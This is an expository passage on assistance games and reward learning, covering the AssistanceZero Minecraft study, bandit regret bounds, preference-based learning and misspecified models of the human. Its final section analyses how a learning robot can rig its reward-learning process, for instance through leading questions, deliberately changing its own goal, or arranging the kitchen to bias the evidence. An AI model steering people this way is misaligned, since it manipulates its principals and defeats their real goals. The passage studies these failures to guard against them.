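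The experiments did not include a full version of reinforcement learning from human feedback. In that method, people usually compare single replies to the same conversation, so the equivalent here would be comparing single actions. But more than half of the assistant's actions are usually just movement, and it is unclear how anyone would judge whether a step left is more helpful than a step up.

In the human study, 16 participants each built a different house. They built it once for practice, then four more times in random order: alone, with the imitating assistant, with AssistanceZero, and with an experienced Minecraft player who couldn't see the blueprint. They didn't know which assistant they had. Participants rated AssistanceZero's helpfulness between that of the imitating assistant and the human helper, with margins of error of 0.3 to 0.5 points on a five-point scale. They needed significantly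 fewer building actions with AssistanceZero than when building alone, and were especially impressed by how it learned from corrections.

These results show that an assistant can infer a very complex goal while working towards it. They don't measure the gap between optimal assistance and learning the goal before acting, because every assistant in the study, including the human one, could watch and build in any order. AssistanceZero did better than the other trained assistants because of how Laidlaw and colleagues trained it. The comparison with a player building alone measures the value of help, and an assistant that learned first and acted second would have provided some of that help too.

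The closest test compares the full assistant with a version whose network has no memory. The full assistant built 25.2 percent of the house. The version without memory built −0.6 percent, meaning its mistakes slightly outweighed its correct blocks, and the player's building actions rose from 154 to 192. These estimates are rough, with margins of about 5 percentage points on the assistant's share. An assistant without memory can still see the current state of the building, including who last changed each block, but it can't combine this with what it saw earlier. So accumulating evidence during the work seems essential in this game, at least for a network trained this way. The result doesn't show how much an assistant would lose if it watched for a while, remembered everything it had seen, and then stopped learning.

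A direct test would use the same assistant but stop updating its prediction of the house after the player's first 20 or 50 building actions, whichever number worked best. Laidlaw and colleagues didn't run such a test. The example of the walls suggests that if this assistant had built them too tall and the player broke one of the extra blocks, it would leave her to remove the others.

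## Many rounds: how the loss grows with time

In the Minecraft study, the assistant had to work out a new blueprint for each house. But a household robot may work for the same person for years, so what it learns this week is useful next week, and its total loss depends on how many days it serves.

Suppose the robot bakes Alice either an apple or a cherry pie every day for T days. She gives each pie a score, which the robot sees. The scores for each pie vary around a fixed average, with a standard deviation of 1. The two averages, μ₁ and μ₂, are unknown, so they make up θ. This is a bandit problem like the one Chan and colleagues studied, except that their robot couldn't see how much the person enjoyed anything. If A_t is the pie the robot bakes on day t, its regret is

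$$R(T) = T\max\{\mu_1,\mu_2\} - \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{T}\mu_{A_t}\Big]$$

This is what the robot loses compared with one that bakes Alice's favourite every day. Let Δ be the difference between the two averages, and suppose it is at most 1. The robot loses Δ each time it bakes the worse pie.

### Trying both pies, then choosing one

A two-phase robot alternates between the pies for m days, then bakes the one with the higher average score every day and ignores Alice's later scores.

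In the first phase, half the pies are the worse kind, so the robot loses Δm/2, which is at most m/2. By the end, it has m/2 scores for each pie, and its estimate of the difference is typically off by about 2/√m. If Δ is much larger than this, the robot will almost certainly choose the right pie. If Δ is much smaller, it may well choose the wrong one, but it then loses little per day. The average daily loss is largest in between, when Δ is about 1.5/√m. The robot then picks the wrong pie 23 percent of the time, for an average loss of 0.34/√m per day.

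Ignoring constants, the worst-case loss is therefore

$$m + \frac{T}{\sqrt m}$$

The first term grows with m and the second shrinks. They are equal when m = T^(2/3), so the total loss also grows as T^(2/3). The table shows both terms for a million days, with the constants included.

| Days spent trying both pies | Loss in the first phase if Δ = 1 | Largest expected loss afterwards |
|---|---|---|
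| 1,000 | 500 | 10,700 |
| 10,000 | 5,000 | 3,400 |
| 100,000 | 50,000 | 970 |

No trial length does well in both columns. A long trial wastes thousands of days if Alice hates one of the pies, and a short one can't show which pie she prefers if she likes them almost equally.

### Learning without a cutoff

A robot that keeps learning can avoid this dilemma. One standard method, called UCB for "upper confidence bound", gives each pie a bonus that shrinks as the robot bakes it more often, and always bakes the pie with the highest sum of average score and bonus. In the version that Garivier and colleagues analyse, a pie that the robot has baked N times gets a bonus of

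$$\sqrt{\frac{2}{N}\log\frac{T}{N}}$$

For a million days, the bonus is 0.43 after 100 pies and 0.03 after 10,000. If one pie scores badly, the robot soon bakes it only rarely, but tries it again whenever the bonus is large enough to offset the low score.

Suppose the robot has to bake the worse pie about 1/Δ² times to be sure that it is worse. Each of these pies loses Δ, so the total loss is about 1/Δ. The loss also can't exceed TΔ, which is the loss from baking the worse pie every day. The smaller of these two limits is largest when Δ = 1/√T, where both are √T. Garivier and colleagues prove that their version of UCB loses at most 33√T + Δ. No policy can improve on the √T growth, because when Δ is around 1/√T, even T scores aren't enough to tell reliably which pie is better.

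Ignoring constants, over a million days a loss that grows as √T reaches 1,000, and one that grows as T^(2/3) reaches 10,000. If the robot served a hundred times as long, the first loss would grow tenfold and the second about 22-fold. In both cases the average loss per day falls towards zero.

These are worst cases over θ, while the gap averages over the robot's prior. If the robot thinks every Δ between 0 and 1 is equally likely, a trial of m days loses m/4 on average, and the days afterwards lose about T/m. The best fixed trial lasts 2√T days, or 2,000 out of a million, and the total expected loss is about 1,000. For a robot that keeps learning, a rough calculation puts the loss at (log T)²/2, or about 100. The gap on this prior is therefore around 900, and it still grows without limit as T grows.

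### When the two rates agree

The loss grows as T^(2/3) because the robot chooses the trial's length in advance without knowing Δ. If it knew Δ, but not which pie was better, it could choose a suitable length, and Garivier and colleagues show that its loss would then be at most 2.04√T + Δ.

A robot that doesn't know Δ can achieve the same rate by deciding when to stop. In Garivier and colleagues' rule, the robot alternates between the pies until, on day t, the difference between their average scores exceeds

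$$\sqrt{\frac{8\log(T/t)}{t}}$$

If Δ is 1, this happens after about 76 days, and if Δ is 0.2, after about 1,300. The robot then commits to the better pie. Its loss is at most 32√T + 2Δ, so in the worst case, the loss of a two-phase robot that can choose when to stop learning grows at the same rate as the loss of one that keeps learning.

It still loses twice as much in the long run. Garivier and colleagues prove this for two actions whose rewards follow normal distributions with the same known variance, when the trial phase alternates between the two actions and T is very large. The proof covers strategies that do well whatever the two averages are. Their regret approaches a constant times log(T)/Δ, and the table gives the smallest possible constant.

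| What the robot knows | Keeps learning | Stops when it chooses, then commits | Fixes the trial in advance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing about Δ | 2 | 4 | not possible |
| Δ, but not which pie is better | 1/2 | 1 | 4 |

With a million days and Δ = 0.2, log(T)/Δ is about 69, so the constants 2 and 4 correspond to losses of about 138 and 276. No stopping rule can reduce the constant below 2.

The factor comes from what the robot learns without adding to its loss. Each score can be treated as evidence against some rival theory about the two averages. If scores have a standard deviation of 1, a theory that is wrong by x about a pie's average loses x²/2 units of support, on average, with each score from that pie. A theory must lose about log T units before the robot can safely ignore it, because a mistake would affect almost all of the T days.

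1. Suppose the robot alternates and then commits. The hardest theory to rule out puts both pies near the midpoint of their true averages, with the worse pie very slightly ahead. It is wrong by Δ/2 about each pie, so one day of each provides Δ²/4 units of evidence. The robot needs 4 log(T)/Δ² such pairs, and each pair includes one worse pie, for a total loss of 4 log(T)/Δ.
2. Suppose instead that the robot keeps learning. It bakes the better pie almost every day, which loses nothing, so it soon knows that pie's average almost exactly. The remaining theories have to be wrong by at least Δ about the worse pie. Each worse pie provides Δ²/2 units of evidence, so 2 log(T)/Δ² of them are enough, for a total loss of 2 log(T)/Δ.

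The two-phase robot gets the same free scores after it commits but doesn't use them.

The result depends on the trial alternating between the pies. Otherwise, a robot could run UCB, call all T days the trial, and formally count as a two-phase robot. *On Explore-Then-Commit Strategies* argues that this isn't a fair counterexample, because alternating is the best way to find out which of two such pies is better. *Instance-dependent sequential limits as an exact information ledger* (2026), which derives the same bounds, needs a similar restriction.

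The advantage of continuing to learn also takes time to appear. In simulations with Δ = 0.2, the robot that stopped learning once it chose did very well over short periods. Other strategies overtook it only when TΔ² was much larger than 10, which here means T much larger than 250 days. The factor can also be smaller with more options. If Alice has one favourite among K pies and likes the others equally, a good two-phase strategy has a long-run regret of at most 1 + 1/√(K−1) times the optimum, which is 2 times for two pies and 1.33 times for ten. Garivier and colleagues conjecture that 2 is the worst case for any number of pies.

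### When only a question teaches

So far, the robot has learned something from every pie it bakes. Suppose instead that Alice eats in another room and never mentions the pie unless the robot asks. Each time the robot asks for a score, the reward falls by c.

A robot still needs about 1/Δ² scores to detect a difference of Δ, but each score now adds at least c to the loss, however similar the pies are. In the earlier problem, comparing similar pies added little loss because the worse one was nearly as good. *Best-of-Both Worlds for linear contextual bandits with paid observations* (2025) explains the change in the same way: the loss from learning grows with 1/Δ² when observations add a loss of their own, and with 1/Δ when they don't.

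If the robot investigates, it loses about c/Δ². If it doesn't, it loses about TΔ. These are equal when Δ = (c/T)^(1/3), and both are then

$$c^{1/3}\,T^{2/3}$$

With a million days and c = 1, the hardest difference is 0.01, and the robot loses about 10,000 whether it asks roughly 10,000 questions or none. Reducing c, the loss from each question, to a thousandth only cuts the total loss to a tenth. Tucker, Biddulph and colleagues (2023), in *Bandits with costly reward observations*, prove that no policy can beat this rate, and that a simple policy that doesn't adapt to the answers achieves it.

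Interleaving therefore can't improve the growth rate, and a stronger result is available. Schur, Lago and Fiez (2026), in *The Price of Knowledge*, prove that for any policy in this problem, there is a two-phase policy whose expected regret is no higher, whatever the true averages are. The argument resembles the earlier one in which a robot worked through its day on paper:

1. The second robot imagines all T days of the first robot. Where the first would bake a pie and ask for a score, the second really bakes it and asks. Where the first would bake without asking, the second writes the name of the pie on a slip of paper and moves on to the next imaginary day.
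2. After the last imaginary day, it draws one slip at random. It bakes that pie on all the remaining days and asks nothing.
3. If 70 of 100 slips say "apple", the first robot would have baked 70 apple pies and 30 cherry pies without asking. The second bakes 100 apple pies with probability 0.7 and 100 cherry pies with probability 0.3. On average, the two robots bake the same pies.

Unlike the earlier proof, this one doesn't need a deterministic world, because the order of the days doesn't matter. Every day is alike, and making a pie without asking a question reveals nothing about Alice's tastes. If her tastes drifted or discounting made later days worth less, moving all the questions to the beginning would change the result.

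The price c of a score also matters when the pies are easy to tell apart. Schur and colleagues find that, ignoring constants and logarithms, a pie that is worse than the best by Δ adds (Δ + c)/Δ² to the regret. With Δ = 0.2, this expression is 5 when c = 0 and 30 when c = 1.

### Four possible rates

Whether a robot can keep its regret growing no faster than √T depends on what each action reveals. *Partial monitoring* (Bartók, Foster and colleagues, 2013) classifies all such problems with finitely many actions and outcomes. In each round, the robot chooses an action while the world chooses an outcome. The robot knows in advance what loss and observation each combination would produce, but it may not see the loss itself. The paper measures regret against the best single action in hindsight and considers the worst case for the best possible algorithm. When outcomes are drawn at random from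 a fixed distribution, this regret can grow at only four rates, ignoring logarithms.

| Type of problem | Regret | Example in Alice's kitchen |
|---|---|---|
| Trivial | 0 | One pie is best whatever she wants |
| Easy | √T | The robot sees whether she liked the pie |
| Hard | T^(2/3) | Only a question that loses a whole pie reveals anything |
| Hopeless | T | Nothing the robot can do reveals anything |

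No problem has a rate between √T and T^(2/3), for example. The same classification holds when an opponent fixes the outcomes in advance, if no action is redundant in certain ways. *Cleaning up the neighborhood* (2018) extends it to all finite games of that kind.

Whether a problem is easy or hard depends on pairs of neighbouring actions, meaning two actions whose regions of optimality share a border. A problem is easy if, for every such pair, the robot can estimate the difference in their losses from what those two actions, and any others that are optimal all along the border, reveal. It is hard if the robot can estimate every difference, but for some pair it has to use an action that is worse than both.

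Pricing is a hard problem of this kind. A shop sets a price each day and learns only whether the customer bought, so it has to try other prices to compare two that are far apart.

Under this definition, a loss for asking questions does not always lead to T^(2/3) growth. Suppose that each day Alice wants either apple or cherry pie, and the robot never sees her reaction. The robot loses 1 for baking the wrong pie, nothing for baking the right one, and a for asking which she wants. Let q be the fraction of days on which she wants cherry. Always baking apple loses q per day on average, and always baking cherry loses 1 − q.

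If a is more than 1/2, asking is never the best action, since one of the pies always loses at most 1/2 per day. Apple and cherry are then neighbours that meet at q = 1/2. The problem is hard because neither pie reveals anything, so the robot has to ask to find out which is better, and every question loses more than the better pie would.

Now suppose that asking loses only 0.3, because Alice answers at once and gets the pie she wants. Asking every day is then the best policy when q is between 0.3 and 0.7. The robot's decision is close when q is near 0.3, where apple and asking are about equally good, and when q is near 0.7, where asking and cherry are. In both cases, asking is one of the two good options and reveals everything the robot needs. The problem is therefore easy, with a regret of √T, even though every question still loses 0.3.

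In the problem with the scores, asking never helps the robot bake a better pie that day. It adds c to the loss from whichever pie the robot bakes, so it can't be the best action and the problem is hard.

*An Information-Theoretic Approach to Minimax Regret in Partial Monitoring* (2019) points out that the classification concerns only how regret grows with T. It therefore leaves out the size of the constants, and a robot that serves Alice for a month could do better on a hard problem with small constants than on an easy one with large constants.

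### When only the final robot counts

Regret includes the bad pies Alice eats while the robot is learning. But suppose a company trains a robot in a test kitchen, throws the pies away, and sells the robot only after training. Then the natural measure is how good the final policy is, and the reward earned during training doesn't matter.

Learning first and acting second suits this objective. In the two-pie problem, a robot that has tried the pies for m days picks one that is worse than the best by at most 0.34/√m on average. To bring this bound down to 0.01, the company needs about 1,200 trial pies, and for 0.001 it needs about 116,000. In general, the number of trials needed for an error of ε grows as 1/ε².

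A policy with low regret doesn't reduce the expected error any faster than a trial that alternates between the pies. If the robot ran UCB for m days in the test kitchen and the company then copied the pie from a randomly chosen day, the expected error would be the regret divided by m, which is about √m/m = 1/√m. The alternating trial has the same rate because the worse pies it bakes no longer count as losses. This objective assumes that the final policy is fixed, so a robot that kept learning from the customer after the sale could do better.

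Zhan, Uehara and colleagues (2023), in *Provable Reward-Agnostic Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, prove a guarantee of this kind for tasks with many steps. The person never gives a score. She sees two complete attempts at the task and says which she prefers. The robot initially doesn't know the reward or how the world responds to its actions. Their algorithm, REGIME, works as follows:

1. The robot explores the world without any reward and builds a model of how actions change it.
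2. It uses this model to choose N pairs of policies. Each new pair is the one that would reveal most about aspects of the reward that earlier pairs left uncertain.
3. It runs the policies and records one attempt by each.
4. The person compares the two attempts in each pair.
5. The robot finds the reward function that makes her answers most likely.
6. It computes the best policy for that reward in its model.

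The theorem makes two assumptions about the person. Her reward is a weighted sum of d features that the robot already knows, with unknown weights θ. Her answers follow the Bradley-Terry-Luce model, in which she prefers attempt 1 to attempt 0 with probability

$$\frac{e^{r_1}}{e^{r_0}+e^{r_1}}$$

where r₀ and r₁ are the total rewards of the two attempts. If one is better by 1, for example, she picks it 73 percent of the time.

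If the model from step 1 is accurate enough, then with probability at least 1 − δ the final policy's expected reward is within ε of the best possible in the set of policies under consideration. The number of comparisons this requires grows as

$$\frac{d^2\log(1/\delta)}{\epsilon^2}$$

times factors for the length of the task and the size of the rewards. Halving ε therefore takes about four times as many answers. The other factors can be very large. The number of answers grows with the fifth power of the number of steps, and exponentially with the largest total reward, because a person who compares two attempts of very different quality always gives the same answer and reveals little about how different they are.

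This procedure is useful for a robot that has to question people. The number of comparisons it needs depends on how complex the reward is, but not on how complex the world is. The first three steps don't use the person's preferences, so the robot can show the same recordings to Alice and her neighbour and learn a different reward from each. Zhan and colleagues say their procedure resembles the one used to train InstructGPT, an early OpenAI language model that learned from human comparisons, because most of the labelling for InstructGPT didn't depend on later training.

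Earlier algorithms with guarantees repeatedly collected new attempts, asked about them and updated the model, so the person had to wait between questions. Zhan and colleagues prove that REGIME needs fewer answers than had been proved sufficient for those algorithms. This compares proofs about particular methods, so it isn't evidence that asking in one batch is better than the best interleaved method. Asking in batches also doesn't rule out a guarantee on regret. Schlaginhaufen, Ouhamma and Kamgarpour (2025), in *Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, prove guarantees for both regret and the final policy, and add a version that asks for comparisons in batches.

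If the questions counted toward the company's loss, the earlier trade-off would return. Asking about 1/ε² questions and then acting for T days with an error of ε would give a total loss of about 1/ε² + εT. This is smallest when ε is about T^(−1/3), which makes the loss of order T^(2/3).

### Preferences that change

All these rates assume that θ stays the same. If Alice's preferences change, a robot that learned them once can lose a constant amount per day, so its regret grows in proportion to T.

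Suppose Alice wants either apple or cherry pie, and each night there is a 1 percent chance that she changes her mind. The right pie earns 1, the wrong one earns 0, and each question subtracts 0.5. A robot that asks on the first day and then stops learning will eventually be right only half the time, and over a million days it loses about 500,000. Asking more questions on the first day wouldn't help, since Alice doesn't know what she will want next year. A robot that asks again every eleven days loses about 0.093 per day, half from questions and half from pies she no longer wants, which adds up to about 93,000 over the million days. Its loss is also proportional to T, but more than five times smaller.

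In this example, only questions reveal her preference. In an assistance game, Alice may also show what she wants each day by how she begins. The robot then needs to learn what her moves mean, and their meaning can change too. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues study this situation over T rounds. In each round, Alice sees her current preference and makes a move. The robot sees the move but not the preference, and replies. Both receive the same reward, between 0 and 1, which the robot sees. The preferences can follow any sequence that doesn't depend on what happens in the game.

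The benchmark for Alice and the robot's total reward is 1 − 1/e, or about 63 percent, of what the best fixed pair of policies in hindsight would have earned. One policy sets Alice's move for each preference, and the other sets the robot's reply to each move. The benchmark is only 63 percent because guaranteeing a larger share is NP-hard even in a single round.

A robot with a single opening phase can fall far below even this reduced benchmark. Suppose Alice can ring a bell once or twice, and the robot has to bring her one of four vessels. For the first 100,000 days she wants either the mixing bowl or the stewpot, and for the next 900,000 either the salad bowl or the frying pan. The best fixed pair of vessels is the salad bowl and the frying pan, which earns 900,000, so the reduced benchmark is about 569,000. A robot that fixes the meaning of the signals in the first 10,000 days and never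 revises it earns at most 100,000, which falls short of the reduced benchmark by about 0.47 per day.

Ananthakrishnan and colleagues give efficient learning algorithms for both Alice and the robot. Over T rounds, their regret against the benchmark grows as T^(3/4), up to logarithms. Alice's algorithm computes a good pair of policies from the preferences she has had so far and plays her policy from that pair. The robot's algorithm keeps a separate record for each of her moves, learns which reply to that move works best, and adapts if the best reply changes. Each time Alice's algorithm changes its policy, the robot has to relearn some of her signals. If she changes p times, the robot's loss from relearning grows as √(Tp). Her algorithm can limit its changes to about √T, which makes the loss grow as √(T × √T), or T^(3/4). Over a million rounds, that is about 1,000 changes and a loss of around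 32,000, ignoring constants.

The second theorem reduces the rate to √T, up to logarithms, if Alice and the robot agree on a code before they start. When Alice wants to change policy, she makes a sequence of moves that encodes the robot's new policy, and the robot adopts it without trial and error. No algorithm can improve on √T in general. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues leave open whether a pair without a code can achieve this rate.

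A robot policy lists one reply for each of Alice's moves, and she chooses the move and reply that best suit her preference. Adding an entry to the list never makes her worse off, but it helps less when the list already covers most of her preferences. Because the lists have these properties, efficient methods for choosing them can guarantee 63 percent of the best total. The third theorem extends the hardness result from one round to many. If regret is measured against a share of the best total above 1 − 1/e (about 63 percent), then unless RP = NP, any algorithm that takes a reasonable amount of time per round must have regret that grows almost in proportion to T or becomes unmanageably large as the game gets bigger. Most computer scientists think that RP and NP, two classes of computational problems, are different.

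If the best pair earned 0.9 per round, the guarantee would therefore allow the learning pair to settle at 0.57. That is a constant loss per round relative to the best pair, and the rates in T don't include it. The bounds also contain large factors for the size of the game. With five moves and five replies, the factor in the T^(3/4) bound is 25 before logarithms. With the logarithms included, the bound for a million rounds is well above a million, so it guarantees nothing.

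The theorems also require Alice to follow a learning algorithm herself and the robot to see the reward in every round. If she never showed whether it had brought the right vessel, the robot would need some other way to learn what her signals mean. The restriction on the sequence of preferences matters too, because Ananthakrishnan and colleagues prove fundamental limits on what a pair can learn if the next preference can depend on earlier rounds, as it might if Alice got tired of whatever the robot had served most.

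## A robot that misreads the person

So far, both robots have had a correct model of Alice, with the right probabilities for what she will say and do under each θ. If the model is wrong, the proof that the gap is never negative fails, and the policy that looks best to an interleaved robot can earn less than a two-phase one.

### A gesture that means nothing

Suppose Alice is equally likely to want a cake or a stew. At breakfast she tells the robot which, and her answer is right 90 percent of the time. Later, before the robot has to fetch the bowl or the pot, she waves an arm towards one of them. The robot believes this gesture indicates the right vessel 99 percent of the time. In fact she is stretching, and her arm is equally likely to go towards either one, whatever she wants to make.

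A two-phase robot stops learning after breakfast and fetches the right vessel 90 percent of the time. An interleaved robot uses both pieces of evidence. If she said "cake" and then waved at the stewpot, it calculates

$$P(\text{cake}) = \frac{0.5 \times 0.9 \times 0.01}{0.5 \times 0.9 \times 0.01 + 0.5 \times 0.1 \times 0.99} = \frac{0.0045}{0.054} \approx 0.083$$

and fetches the pot. If the answer and the gesture agree, it does what both suggest. It therefore follows the gesture every time and succeeds 50 percent of the time. When the two agree, which happens on half of all days, it is right 90 percent of the time, and when they conflict, only 10 percent.

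| Robot | Success its model predicts | Actual success |
|---|---|---|
| Learns first, then acts | 90% | 90% |
| Keeps learning | 99% | 50% |

The robot estimates that continuing to learn adds 9 percentage points, but doing so actually subtracts 40. The error does harm only because it changes a decision. When the gesture and the answer conflict, the robot follows the gesture only if it thinks the gesture is more reliable. If it had believed the gesture was right 85 percent of the time, it would still have been wrong about Alice, but it would have ignored the gesture and done as well as the two-phase robot.

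A separate first phase protects the robot only from errors about what comes later. If instead the breakfast answer were no better than a coin flip and the gesture really were 99 percent reliable, the two-phase robot would succeed half the time and the interleaved robot 99 percent of the time.

The interleaved robot could discover its mistake if it allowed for one. Under its model, conflicts should happen on about 11 percent of days, but they happen on half of them. If it starts with a 5 percent belief that the gesture is meaningless, one conflict raises that belief to 20 percent. Above 18 percent, the robot trusts the answer over the gesture, so a second conflict the next day would no longer mislead it. A robot that is certain of its model attributes every conflict to a bad answer at breakfast and never improves.

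### People who don't fit the model

The gesture example exaggerates the error to make the arithmetic clear. Experiments give some idea of how models of people go wrong in practice.

The learning algorithm in Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' grid experiment has a parameter λ for how close to optimal the robot expects the person to be. If λ is zero, the robot treats her moves as random and learns nothing from them. If λ is very large, it expects her to take the best path, but many different rewards share the same best path, just as every θ above 1/2 led an expert to make two paperclips. When they varied λ with the instructive demonstrator, regret was lowest at an intermediate value. The simulated person had adapted her path to what the robot expected, so this result shows which robot is easiest to teach, not how much a robot loses by misjudging a person who hasn't adapted to it.

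Smitha Milli and Anca Dragan studied that kind of misjudgement in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*. They proved that wrongly expecting a person to teach is a worse mistake than failing to expect it. Their proof ranks four pairs of people and robots. The table gives each pair's expected reward in the block game when the robot's prior for the squat shape is 0.2.

| Alice | Robot | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|
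| Teaches | Expects teaching | 2 |
| Teaches | Doesn't expect teaching | 1.6 |
| Builds as though alone | Doesn't expect teaching | 1.6 |
| Builds as though alone | Expects teaching | 1.2 |

In any game where Alice and the robot share a reward, the numbers can't rise from one row to the next. Rows 1 and 2 have the same Alice, and the robot in row 1 is the best reply to her. Rows 2 and 3 have the same robot, and the Alice in row 2, who teaches, does at least as well with it as the Alice in row 3, who ignores it. Rows 3 and 4 have the same Alice, and the robot in row 3 is the best reply to her.

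Milli and Dragan then tested robots on the paths of the 60 people in Ho and colleagues' experiment with the coloured tiles. Each robot guessed from a person's path which of eight reward functions the person had. As the proof predicts, a robot that expected teaching did significantly worse with people who were just doing the task than a literal robot did with people who were teaching. But the literal robot also did slightly better than the robot that expected teaching when people were trying to teach, although the difference was not statistically significant.

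When Milli and Dragan replaced the people with simulated teachers, the robot that expected teaching beat the literal one, so real teachers must differ from the model. Part of the difference is that the teaching model was the better fit for only 70 percent of the people asked to teach. The others acted more like people doing the task. In a simulation with that mixture, the accuracy of the robot that expected teaching fell to 90 percent, while the literal robot's hardly changed. This explains only part of the result, because a robot with 90 percent accuracy would still have beaten the literal one. People must also depart from the model in ways that Milli and Dragan didn't identify.

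Giving the robot a model that predicted people better didn't help. Milli and Dragan prove that a better predictor can even be worse at inferring goals, using an example with nine observations. In a kitchen version, Alice makes a cake on three mornings, starting with eggs twice and flour once, and a stew on six, starting with flour twice and onions four times. One model has exactly these frequencies. Another wrongly gives her a two-in-three chance of starting a stew with flour. The first model gives her observed choices four times the probability that the second does, but if the robot starts at even odds between cake and stew, seeing flour leaves it undecided. With the second model, seeing flour raises its probability of a stew to 2/3, which matches the data, since she made a stew on two of the three mornings she started with flour.

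The robot starts with even odds on stew and cake, but she makes twice as many stews as cakes. The second model does better only because its mistake about flour happens to cancel this mistake in the prior. With the right prior, the first model would also have given 2/3.

Lazarski and Fisac claim in their reply that the person has control, and if she learns to use it, it can make up for a bad start. In the block game, a robot that expects teaching earns 0.4 less per build than the literal robot while Alice builds as though she were alone, and 0.4 more once she learns to signal. If learning takes her five builds, the robot has made up the loss after ten builds in total.

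Milli and Dragan's data can't settle this disagreement, because they measured whether the robot guessed the right reward, and the people in the experiment couldn't react to the robot. The experiment also had two phases, in which each person demonstrated and then the robot guessed, so misreading people is a problem for reward learners too.

### Treating a person's biases as unknown

A designer can also let the robot learn about the person's mistakes while it learns her goal. De Peuter and Kaski, in *Zero-Shot Assistance in Sequential Decision Problems* (2023), built an assistant that suggests actions to a person, who then decides what to do. The assistant keeps a belief about her reward and her biases, and updates it when she accepts or rejects a suggestion. It plans with a form of tree search that samples a possible reward and set of biases from this belief for each simulated future.

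In one task, simulated people planned a day trip by choosing from 100 places. About half of them had an anchoring bias and refused to consider adding any place more than 500 metres from their current route. An assistant that didn't allow for the bias could mistake such a refusal for a lack of interest in the place. After 11 interactions, De Peuter and Kaski's assistant did significantly better than both a version that assumed nobody had the bias and one that assumed everybody did.

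In the other task, people managed the stock of three products over 50 steps and tended to overestimate or underestimate demand.

| Assistant | Average reward |
|---|---|
| None | 123.7 |
| Watches for ten steps, then takes over | 165.6 |
| Takes over, but hands back control when unsure | 163.1 |
| Gives advice at every step | 185.5 |
| Takes over, already knowing the reward | 187.6 |

The second assistant is two-phase. The third is interleaved, because it learns whenever it returns control to the person. They did about equally well, with standard errors of about 9, so learning while acting had no visible advantage here. Both inferred the person's biases, so inferring biases doesn't explain why advice did so much better. Advice also did better than taking over in the day trips, and De Peuter and Kaski think this is largely because the person can ignore bad advice. The same may be true of the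 stock task, since an assistant that takes over has no such protection when its estimate is wrong.

The assistant's model of the simulated people was correct except for the unknown values it had to infer, so the experiment didn't test what happens when the model has the wrong form. De Peuter and Kaski say it is unlikely that anyone could build a perfect model of a human. Citing earlier work, they also note that a robot can't always separate biases from goals, even with unlimited data. For example, if Alice asks for a stew, she may want a stew, or she may want a cake and always ask for the opposite of what she wants. The robot can tell these apart only if it starts with some assumption about how people make mistakes.

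### Steering the answers

A robot that learns while acting can also affect what Alice says. Suppose she is equally likely to want a cake or a stew. Getting the dish she wants is worth 1 to her if it's the cake and 0.5 if it's the stew, and the wrong dish is worth nothing. If the robot asks a neutral question, she answers truthfully and the average reward is 0.75. If it says "You'd like a cake, wouldn't you?", she agrees nine times in ten, whichever dish she wants.

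If a designer scores the robot by treating whatever Alice says as her goal, the leading question scores 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.95 and the neutral one scores 0.75. A robot trained on this score would learn to ask the leading question, and Alice's actual reward would fall from 0.75 to 0.475.

Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020), in *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, define two conditions that would rule out this kind of steering. A learning process is *unriggable* if the reward function that the agent expects to learn, averaged over what might happen, doesn't depend on how it behaves. It is *uninfluenceable* if some fact about the world settles the reward and the agent only finds out about that fact. In symbols, if μ stands for a way the world might be and h for everything the agent has seen, there must be fixed probabilities P(R | μ) such that

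$$P(R \mid h) = \sum_{\mu} P(R \mid \mu)\,P(\mu \mid h)$$

The second condition implies the first. In their example, a child asks one parent whether to become a banker or a doctor and adopts the answer as a goal. Being a banker is worth 10 to a child who wants to be a banker, and being a doctor is worth 1 to a child who wants to be a doctor.

- If the parents always agree, the process is uninfluenceable, because asking either parent reveals the same fact.
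- If each parent is equally likely to give either answer, independently of the other, the process is unriggable but influenceable. Before asking, the child has no reason to prefer one parent. But if the mother would say banker and the father doctor, the child's goal depends on whom the child asks.
- If the child knows that the mother will say banker and the father doctor, the process is riggable, and the child asks the mother.

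A riggable process can make an agent waste reward. Suppose asking the mother lowers the value of either career by 2. The child still asks her, because 10 − 2 is more than 1, even though asking makes both careers worse.

An unriggable process isn't always safe either. In another of their examples, a coin flip decides whether an agent plays chess as white or black, and its goal is for its own side to win. Before the coin lands, the agent can reverse the goal so that it aims for its own side to lose. Either way, "white wins" and "black wins" are equally likely to become the goal, so the process is unriggable. But the agent reverses the goal because losing on purpose is much easier than winning.

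Armstrong and colleagues prove a partial converse. If we allow enough possible worlds, an unriggable process is equivalent, on average, to an uninfluenceable one. For example, a child who can ask only one parent can't distinguish parents who answer independently from parents who always agree, because each parent says "banker" half the time in both cases.

An assistance problem meets the stronger condition because Alice's wishes are fixed before the robot does anything, and her answers are only evidence about them. A robot with a correct model knows that she would agree to the leading question whatever she wanted. If it asked that question, it would learn nothing and then make a cake for an expected reward of 0.5, so it asks the neutral question and gets 0.75. The robot can choose which evidence to collect, but it can't expect that evidence to move its belief in a direction it chooses.

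A robot with a wrong model of Alice can steer her answers without trying to. If the robot thinks the leading question is as reliable as the neutral one, it expects 0.75 from either. It will ask the leading question if that is slightly quicker, and Alice will get 0.475.

Some robots deliberately influence people in order to learn from them. *Robots Influencing Humans to Reveal their Goals during Collaboration and Competition* (2026) describes a robot that steers an interaction towards situations where the person's next action will best reveal her goal. For example, it might put the bowl and the pot on opposite sides of the kitchen, so that Alice's first step shows which she wants. This is useful if the robot's predictions are right. The method needs a bank of policies that describe how people with each goal would act. The paper leaves to future work tests of how well the method tolerates errors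 in perceiving human behaviour.

A robot that searches for revealing situations can make errors in its model worse, because it prefers situations in which the model makes confident predictions, even where that confidence is misplaced. In the gesture example, the robot would choose to prompt Alice to gesture over asking her again.

### Whether a separate first phase helps

Dividing the work into two phases doesn't remove the risk by itself. Both of Armstrong and colleagues' examples already have two phases. The child asks before starting a career, and the chess agent changes its goal before the game. Each agent chooses its first-phase actions for their effect on later reward. An agent following the best two-phase policy chooses its questions in the same way, so if the learning process is riggable, the agent has the same reason to rig it as one following an interleaved policy.

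Two stricter designs help. If the robot chooses its questions only to estimate θ accurately, it has no reason to favour answers that are easy to satisfy, although it might still ask a misleading question by mistake. If the designer writes a fixed list of questions, the robot can't pick questions that steer the person toward such answers, but it also can't adapt its questions to earlier answers.

A separate learning phase also limits when steering can happen, because nothing the robot does after that phase changes its estimate of θ. A robot that interleaves learning and acting can steer at any time of day. For instance, it could put the stewpot on a high shelf and then count Alice's use of the bowl as evidence that she wanted a cake.

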